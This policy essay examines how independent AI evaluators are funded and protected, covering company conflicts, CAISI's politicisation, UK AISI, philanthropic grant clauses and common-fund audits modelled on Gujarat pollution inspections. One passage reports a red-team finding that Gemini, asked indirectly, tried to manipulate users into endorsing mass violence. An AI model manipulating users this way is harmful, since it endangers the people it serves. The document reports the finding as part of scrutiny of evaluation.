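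The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and concludes that financial dependence undermines oversight. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but US law has since barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

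How far the comparison applies to Accenture depends on whom its evaluators serve. A bank that hires them to test its own use of AI can weigh the conflict of interest and choose another firm. If they assess Anthropic's models for the public, Accenture's interest in selling Claude is a good reason to want a second evaluator that has no stake in selling it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI fired him over the way he communicated with METR and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety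 groups. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company gave no further details publicly. METR declined to comment.

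Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and privacy may limit what it can say about them. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. It did not, and METR was among the four groups in the programme that OpenAI began in November.

The case still matters for embedded evaluation, whichever account is correct, because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. An employee who believes that two colleagues lost their jobs for talking to METR will probably say less. The three researchers warned of this chilling effect. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect honest employees, who could follow it, and the company, which could cite it if someone broke it.

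### What AEF-1 would close

Evaluators have proposed their own safeguards. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results, and they need to be open about how they worked. Dave and colleagues add that AEF-1 covers pay that depends on the result and recusal of people with a conflict of interest.

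In 2026 the forum added conditions that embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and have no significant commercial ties to the developer. Accenture would probably not meet the last condition for assessing Anthropic.

The table compares AEF-1 with a simple ban on company payments.

| Route | Ban on company payments | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
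| Choice of topic | Leaves it open | Evaluator controls the scope of a test, but not which tests get funding |
| Renewal of money | Closes it for companies only | Pay cannot depend on the result, but a client can still go elsewhere |
| Access | Leaves it open | Sets a minimum for each test, with no guarantee of the next |
| Computing credits | Closes it if gifts in kind count | Requires enough computing, but the developer may supply it |
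| Publication approval | Leaves it open | Largely closes it |
| Equity | Leaves it open | Recusal can cover direct holdings |
| Future jobs | Leaves it open | Recusal can cover a job offer, but hardly a hope |
| Beliefs and social ties | Leaves it open | Recusal can cover a marriage, but not a shared outlook |

AEF-1 is strongest on publication, where the drug trials show how much damage selective reporting can do, and weakest on what happens after a test ends. Adan and colleagues note that the standard applies to one evaluation at a time, so it cannot show whether an evaluator will be able to continue working. The evaluators' forum cannot guarantee that alone, because continued work depends on long-term funding and on access that a developer cannot withdraw if it dislikes the findings.

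## Does government funding make an evaluator independent?

Government is the obvious source of long-term money for evaluators. Public funding makes an evaluator more independent of companies, because it can still pay its staff if it loses a developer's goodwill. But the evaluator then depends on ministers, who may want a national company to win contracts abroad, or want to keep a dangerous finding quiet until they have decided what to do about it.

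Ministers can get the outcome they want without changing a score. They can appoint a sympathetic head, dismiss a difficult one or cut the evaluator's budget. They can change the reporting line so that a political adviser sees each finding first, or declare a result secret. They can also ignore the findings, which is the hardest to spot because the testing goes on as before.

By most accounts, the Trump administration did all of these things to CAISI in 2026 except cut its budget, which it asked Congress to raise.

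### What happened to the American centre

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him once it realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Commerce says it chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Commerce may have had a fair reason to avoid a director who had recently worked for a company he would test. But it could have checked his career before picking him, and recusal might have dealt with the conflict.

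On 5 May Commerce announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that by 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website without explanation. The deletion hid little information, since the link later led to CAISI's own site and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the same agreements. It adds that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

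The June order to pause publication mattered more. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI would continue testing in private.

The centre has still published some work. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, completed an average of 17 steps of UK AISI's 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. NIST has since posted work on incident readiness and a draft guide to uplift studies.

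Both July assessments were about Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. One innocent explanation is that anyone can download an open-weight model, so a report on one reveals less than a report on an unreleased model that a company has shared in confidence. Still, the public could read about the weaknesses of foreign rivals while CAISI's findings on unreleased American models stayed private.

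Fall left in July after three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that a Commerce spokesperson confirmed Fall was stepping down but gave no reason. The director of NIST took over as acting head.

Members of both parties in Congress objected. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Commerce to justify the directors' departures, the deleted page and the halt to reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, but Commerce has confirmed only that he stepped down.

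Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models left out censorship and propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study those subjects and publish results where appropriate. Wanting to protect American companies would not explain the omission.

### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the order apparently followed a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

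CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer says the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence. It says CAISI also played only a minor part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and a secret test result may have mattered more than those sources knew. Officials can also have good reasons to go beyond a test, such as intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. But as long as the findings stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed them, overruled them or never read them.

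### The undisclosed testing framework

The June pause stemmed from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, although a month earlier it had described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing.

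The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the Brennan Center argues that, in practice, developers know they could face legal and financial trouble if they release a model without government approval. It also points out that nobody knows what happens if the testers need more than 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

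The White House said it had finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

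The government's first response was 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it refused to release any of another 30 records, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government refused to release any of its records on the AI review framework, but it supplied an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could get early access to a model. The first message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

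Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of partners would reveal companies' customers and might help attackers choose targets, and a developer could train its model on a published benchmark. The case is weaker for withholding the draft executive order that the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The government withheld the draft under an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice, and did not cite national security.

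### Moving towards the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

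Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from rules. It also cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House post, helped delay the executive order until officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

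A White House official gave The Information a different explanation, saying that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. Supporters of the move think it could also bring the centre more prominence and money. They can point to the Mythos case, in which CAISI had the expertise in June but not the access. Budd, who wanted more publication, also agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical.

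Both sides may be right, because a move can increase an evaluator's influence while reducing its independence. The informality of this one strengthens the critics' case. With a written transfer, Congress would know who can change a report and whom to question about it. An informal transfer leaves Commerce formally responsible for decisions that others may be making. A permanent director, published findings on American models and a larger budget would all count in favour of the move, though CAISI was still waiting for the larger budget in early December.

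### Why UK AISI still publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute is also part of a ministry and has no power over developers. Yet it published cyber evaluation results for two Chinese models in July and for two OpenAI models in December.

UK AISI also appears to have more influence than CAISI. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The cards would omit anything CAISI reported in secret, so they may exaggerate the gap.

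The table compares the possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | UK AISI | CAISI/CAISSI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost six times CAISI's funding in July | $10 million appropriation | Helps explain the number of findings, but CAISI published an assessment in May on the same budget |
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Does not fit, because neither has them |
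| Distance from leaders | Its technology chief advises the prime minister | Officials moving towards the White House | Does not fit, because the UK institute is close to power too |
| Stable leadership | An interim director since September 2025 | Two directors gone by July | Fits partly, though the order to stop reports came while Fall was in charge |
| Whose models it tests | Mostly foreign companies' | Mostly American companies' | Plausible, since a bad result costs British ministers less |
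| Ministers' wishes | They let it publish | They told it to pause | Fits best |

The best explanation for UK AISI's freedom to publish is that ministers have allowed it, and they could change their minds. Its record shows that an evaluator can be close to a government and still publish, but it doesn't show that British law would protect it from a hostile minister. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government itself, for instance one about a model it had just bought for the health service.

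### Which protections would hold

A legal duty to publish would address the problem most directly. The law could give CAISI 60 days after a model's release to publish which version it tested, how it tested it and what it found. Officials could withhold details on security grounds, but would have to give a written reason and send the full report to the relevant committees of Congress. They would also have to publish an index of withheld reports, like the one in the Protect Democracy case. Courts can order an agency to meet a specific legal deadline, but have much less power to enforce a general promise of openness. The weak point is the security exception, which officials could apply too broadly unless a judge or inspector general can review their decisions.

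A founding statute would protect the centre's existence and list its tasks. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June, would provide one and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. But a minister can comply with a statute that requires tests and still ignore the results. The Treasury funds the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, but the law gives the office complete discretion over its economic forecasts. In September 2022 ministers still announced large tax cuts without publishing one of its forecasts.

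**Fixed terms** would protect directors from dismissal less than they appear to. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single head of an agency with significant executive power from dismissal by the president. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the rule to an agency with narrower powers. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Court let the president dismiss members of two boards while their lawsuits continued. The Court heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, in December 2025. Even if that case leaves some protection for multi-member commissions, a single director with regulatory powers could not count on it.

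A director who only tests and reports would have a better argument for protection from removal, because *Seila Law* left room to protect some lower-ranking officials with limited duties. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors, which would give its director more influence but make the job harder to protect.

Recent experience suggests that publication rules hold up better than fixed terms of office. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept publishing jobs figures after the dismissal.

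US law protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, though they must take classified findings to an inspector general or another authorised channel. But one of the two boards in *Wilcox* hears federal employees' appeals, and its members may hesitate to rule against a president who can dismiss them.

Multi-year budgets would let CAISSI hire without waiting for Congress each autumn. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of funding in 2024, when it upheld the US consumer finance regulator's standing budget, which needs no annual vote. But in September 2025 it let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved while a lawsuit continued. A multi-year budget therefore protects an evaluator better from delays in Congress than from a president who refuses to spend the money.

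**A separate agency** would remove the conflict between evaluating AI and the Commerce Department's main mission of economic growth. CAISI's tasks under its new name include guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War. Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, but the head of any department would still answer to the president.

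Congress could instead put an evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court barred that official from carrying out laws, but an evaluator in the same branch should be allowed to test models and report to Congress. It could not license or restrict a model, and it would have to persuade developers to cooperate, as CAISI does now.

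Having several evaluators would make it harder for one minister to silence them all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They could catch the NSA's mistakes, but the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would designate them. Independence from ministers requires at least one evaluator with a different funder and its own access to models. UK AISI has a separate funder, but the White House's September request to hold back new models from it shows that its access is less secure.

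## How can philanthropic funders help without gaining control?

A foundation can quickly fund an evaluator that depends on neither ministers nor developers. In August 2026 the EU AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it lacked good tests of whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $200,000 grant to the non-profit Apart Research for a six-month task force to develop such tests before that power took effect. By contrast, the US government's testing centre was still waiting in December for the money to fill 34 posts that NIST had requested for 2027.

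Philanthropy is also well suited to funding shared tools, which are hard to sell at a profit. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of evaluation results. The same amount would pay for one person at the US centre for about nine weeks, by IFP's estimate. A legal defence fund for testers is another natural use of philanthropic money, because their most likely opponent in court is a developer.

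Foundations can also support work that a developer would be unlikely to commission. FAR.AI, another non-profit, found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request made directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge is now funding FAR.AI's next tests. But FAR.AI also charges AI developers for consulting, so it still receives company money alongside the charitable grant. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it does this consulting under strict independence safeguards.

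Philanthropy cannot replace a government's powers. A foundation cannot order a developer to hand over a model, give staff security clearances or act on a dangerous result. Its board, which voters cannot replace, can also change its priorities at any time. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for assessments "unpredictable and insufficient".

### Who gives, and for what

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the table, which lists some of the main grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the October grant as general support. That grant is more than twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation, though it may cover several years.

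The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) develops standards and tools for auditing AI companies. Its co-founder Miles Brundage also led the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI wanted $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. The equivalent figure in IFP's $84 million budget for a government centre is about $456,000, and that budget includes computing, contracts and overhead as well as staff. The $7.5 million AVERI had raised by January would fund a full team for about 14 months.

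| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | $36 million | AI safety research group's running costs |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | General support |
| Several donors | AVERI | $7.5 million | Start-up costs |
| Founders Pledge | FAR.AI | $500,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | $200,000 | Manipulation measures for the EU AI Office |
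| Founders Pledge | EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Public dashboard of results |

Coefficient Giving has also run an open call for evaluation projects. It asked for harder tests of what AI agents can do, research into how to interpret and predict test results, and better ways to give outsiders secure access to models. The new tests had to concern global catastrophes, so a test for biased hiring advice would not have qualified. Coefficient Giving particularly wanted tests of cyberattacks, automated AI research, strategy in unfamiliar and hostile settings, and the ability to undermine human oversight.

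Funders may support campaigns as well as tests. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's position on AI safety. It fears that politicians could dismantle the AI Security Institute. The grant may be a sensible way to protect evaluators, but Leicht criticised this mix of testing and lobbying money. Separate grants and staff would help, as would a rule against giving campaigners early access to findings.

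### Donors who own AI shares

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cyber defence, young people and the safety of AI models. The model safety grants include support for independent institutions that evaluate models, but he did not say how much those institutions would get. According to WTOP, Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when the foundation chose him to run the programme.

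The foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). If an evaluator's report lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, ten times the size of those grants. The foundation might still welcome the report, because its stated purpose is to make sure AI benefits everyone. But outsiders cannot check its motives, so an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models should treat the foundation's money as company money.

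Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the same caution applies. Anthropic also says much of its AI safety research will stay inside the company, so evaluators may receive little of the money.

Gifts from employees are a harder case. An engineer worried about her employer's models may be the person most eager to pay for scrutiny, but she probably also owns shares in the company. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI accepts donations from non-executive staff of frontier AI companies and that no donor supplies a majority of its funding. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to similar gifts, except from senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation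 "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

METR's stricter rule is safer for an organisation that assesses particular companies. Olson reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one. An evaluator that accepted $100,000 from such an employee, along with the match, would also receive $300,000 from Anthropic. AVERI has less need for the rule while it mainly writes standards, but it also plans pilot audits.

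Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks such rules miss the larger problem. He mapped the links around the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and AVERI, and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors. He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

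His map counts a former job at OpenAI as a connection whether or not it ever affected a finding. He also expects the reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that public trust depends on how the whole structure looks. That is a fair point about trust, but evaluators can still distinguish between donors by their financial interests. A donor who no longer gains when AI shares rise has one less reason to want a favorable report. The OpenAI Foundation still has that reason, because it holds a stake in OpenAI worth $130 billion.

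### A grant agreement, clause by clause

Suppose a foundation wants to give a non-profit evaluator $2 million a year. It can give up control over the work, but its trustees still have to know that the money does some good, so each clause below involves a trade-off.

The grant runs for three years, and the foundation decides on renewal a year before it ends, so the evaluator doesn't have to worry about next year's funding each time it writes a report. The foundation may have to keep paying for mediocre work, so the agreement should let it end the grant early for fraud or a failure to publish anything, but never because of what the evaluator concludes.

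**Unrestricted funding** lets the evaluator decide what to test, which weakens the funder's hold over topics. Some funders already accept this. For example, about 93% of the money that Coefficient has given Epoch AI since 2022 was for general support. The drawback is that a foundation can no longer tell its own donors what a particular dollar bought. US law also limits this approach, because a private foundation that funds a for-profit evaluator must specify the purpose and collect reports on the spending. A foundation that needs to earmark money should earmark it for a tool or a subject, not for a test of one named company's model.

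**The foundation does not approve methods or results.** It reads each report when the public does. A suitable model for this clause is the policy of Proof News, a newsroom that accepts donations for coverage of particular topics but will "cede no right of review" over what it publishes. Under this clause, the foundation might learn from a journalist that it paid for a serious mistake. It can still set standards before anyone applies, as Coefficient did when it asked for secret test questions and clear records of how each test was run. But asking for changes after seeing the tasks would be a form of approval.

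**Public disclosure.** The foundation and the recipient publish their agreement, the amount and any restrictions. Disclosure lets readers look for the funder's influence, though it does not remove it. The *Funding Policy* of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups donors into bands by amount. Only Open Philanthropy is in the top band, which starts at $10 million, so readers can see who the largest donor is but not how much of the budget it supplies. METR's list of funders names more than a dozen sources, including the UK's AI Security Institute, but gives no amounts. Publishing exact figures may put off donors who value their privacy, but this clause makes the foundation itself more accountable.

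**A limit on one funder's share** would prevent any funder from supplying more than half of the evaluator's income. This reduces the power a funder has when nobody can replace it, but a strict limit can deprive the evaluator of a lot of money. If Coefficient had been allowed only to match Epoch AI's other listed donors, Epoch would have received less than a tenth of the donations it did. A better clause would lower the limit from 80% to 50% over four years, while the foundation helps find other donors. The foundation would then have to spend time on fundraising, and may have to withhold money from good work if nobody else gives.

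The foundation gives 12 months' notice before withdrawing funding, or pays a year's grant instead. This prevents it from immediately punishing the evaluator for a finding it dislikes. However, the foundation has to set aside money that it might prefer to spend on something more urgent.

Under conflict-of-interest rules, foundation staff who own shares in a developer, or whose partners work for one, take no part in decisions about the grant. The evaluator keeps a register of such interests among its own people. CSET reviews its register regularly and whenever a new project starts, and can take people off a project. Because the field is small, excluding foundation staff may mean losing the advice of the colleagues who understand the work best.

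**Outside review.** Every two years, reviewers from other fields examine the evaluator's methods and a sample of its tests, including some unpublished ones. Neither the foundation nor the evaluator can choose the reviewers alone. The review lets the foundation learn whether the work is good without supervising it, and it's the only clause that does much to check beliefs the funder and evaluator share. The foundation has to pay for the review and accept a public verdict on its own judgement.

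### When a funder leaves

Concentrated funding can harm an evaluator even if the funder never interferes. Two hypothetical evaluators each spend $10 million a year and hold $5 million in reserve. Each raises $2 million from small donors. The first gets the other $8 million from one foundation, while the second gets $1.6 million from each of five foundations.

If the first evaluator loses its foundation, it is short $8 million a year and its reserve runs out in seven and a half months. Twelve months' notice would give it nineteen and a half months to find another funder. If the second evaluator loses one of its five foundations, its reserve lasts more than three years. At AVERI's planned cost per person, the first could afford about 4 of its 22 staff on its remaining income, and the second about 18.

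Now suppose each foundation has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. Both evaluators then lose $800,000 a year on average, but the first has a 10% chance each year of losing 80% of its income. The second has a 41% chance of losing at least one foundation, so it will often have a smaller shortfall to deal with. It has only about a 0.9% chance of losing three or more, which would cost it nearly half its income or more.

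Five funders also mean more paperwork. If each one takes six weeks of staff time a year, the second evaluator spends about $214,000 more on applications and reports than the first, roughly 2% of its budget. The protection against losing all its funding at once is worth the money, provided the five foundations are independent. If they all hold AI shares and would all stop giving after a market crash, the second evaluator could lose all $8 million at once, just like the first. Evaluators should therefore ask where each funder's wealth comes from as well as count their funders.

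### Gifts to a government evaluator

Giving money to the US testing centre is harder than giving it to a non-profit. A US agency can add outside money to its budget only if a law allows it. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, may legally accept gifts that help its work. But federal criminal law generally forbids outsiders to pay government employees for doing their government jobs, so a foundation cannot top up a scientist's salary at the centre to match an AI company's offer.

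The proposed EPIC Act would create a separate channel by setting up a non-profit foundation to support NIST. Congress has already authorised such foundations for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the departments of agriculture and energy, according to Senator Coons's office. Senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in April 2025 (Senator Coons's office, *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill to create foundation*, 2025). A year later, AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) still listed no action on the House version after its introduction.

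The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* contains several of the protections in the model agreement. The foundation's bylaws would have to set "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how it uses their gifts. Its yearly reports would name every donor and any restrictions on their gifts. Commerce Department employees could not vote on its 11-member board, and nobody from the foundation could exercise administrative control over a federal employee. Board members and staff would have to stay out of decisions that affected their own finances or those of a company they were negotiating a job with.

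However, the bill does not stop AI developers from giving to the foundation. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation, which would need a plan to support itself within five years. At IFP's rate, $1.25 million pays for fewer than four people. Under that pressure, the foundation would be tempted to ask for donations from the richest companies in the field, whose models NIST's centre tests.

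In 2018 NIH cancelled a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay for most of it through NIH's foundation. An internal review found that officials had courted the companies, and that their contacts appeared to have biased the study towards finding a benefit. Naming the donors would not have prevented this. To reduce the same risk at NIST, Congress could ban gifts from companies whose products NIST tests, or require a NIST foundation to pool such gifts and spend them on something other than testing.

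The UK has already tried a version of this for AI alignment research. In February 2026 OpenAI gave money for independent work, and the AI Security Institute runs the programme through its existing grant process (Business Today, 2026). This is better than having OpenAI pick the researchers itself. But the institute also tests OpenAI's models, so it should keep the staff who manage this money away from those tests.

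Even a well-protected NIST Foundation would only supplement the public budget. IFP wants it to pay for fellowships and partnerships with industry, and says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. If donors paid for the core work too, Congress would have an excuse to cut the budget, and CAISI would depend on people whom voters cannot remove.

### Who pays the secondees?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies while still paying them. In a letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz objected that this lets wealthy donors shape AI policy from inside the government. He cited a press report that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Coefficient's main donor, was paying for fellows in AI roles at the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the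 National Security Council. Agencies do not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office, so Cruz asked Commerce for a list of names, titles and duties.

In April 2024, the White House's AI talent task force had instead urged agencies and outside institutions to consider expanding these exchanges, arguing that agencies needed more staff. President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and by then they had hired about 150 people for AI roles. Secondees are also subject to many of the same ethics laws as federal employees, including a criminal ban on working on matters that affect their outside employer's finances.

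That ban covers the employer but not necessarily the foundation that funds the employer, which is the connection that worried Cruz. His letter does not identify a decision that a secondee changed, and it moves quickly from Moskovitz's donations to the claim that large AI companies were advancing their own agenda. But his request for names was reasonable, and agencies could meet it by publishing each secondee's role, employer and original funder. The NIST Foundation could also pay fellows from a pooled fund, so that no donor chose a fellow or where that fellow worked. Secondees could then write code and build tests, while permanent staff chose which models to examine and signed the findings.

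## Can AI companies pay for evaluation through a common fund?

Developers earn money from frontier models and create most of the risk, so there is a fair case for making them pay for the tests. But paying evaluators directly gives them a reason to be lenient. A common fund would remove that reason while still using the companies' money. Companies would pay in under a fixed rule, and someone else would choose and pay the evaluator for each model, so a developer that disliked a report could not cancel the evaluator's contract.

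Very few industries pay for evaluation through a common fund. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Their experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat created an exception, and it is the best evidence on whether the idea works.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

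Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but the full set of measurements would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to be assigned an auditor at random, and left the existing system in place for the other 240. Each assigned auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat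 readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks.

Across all pollutants, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

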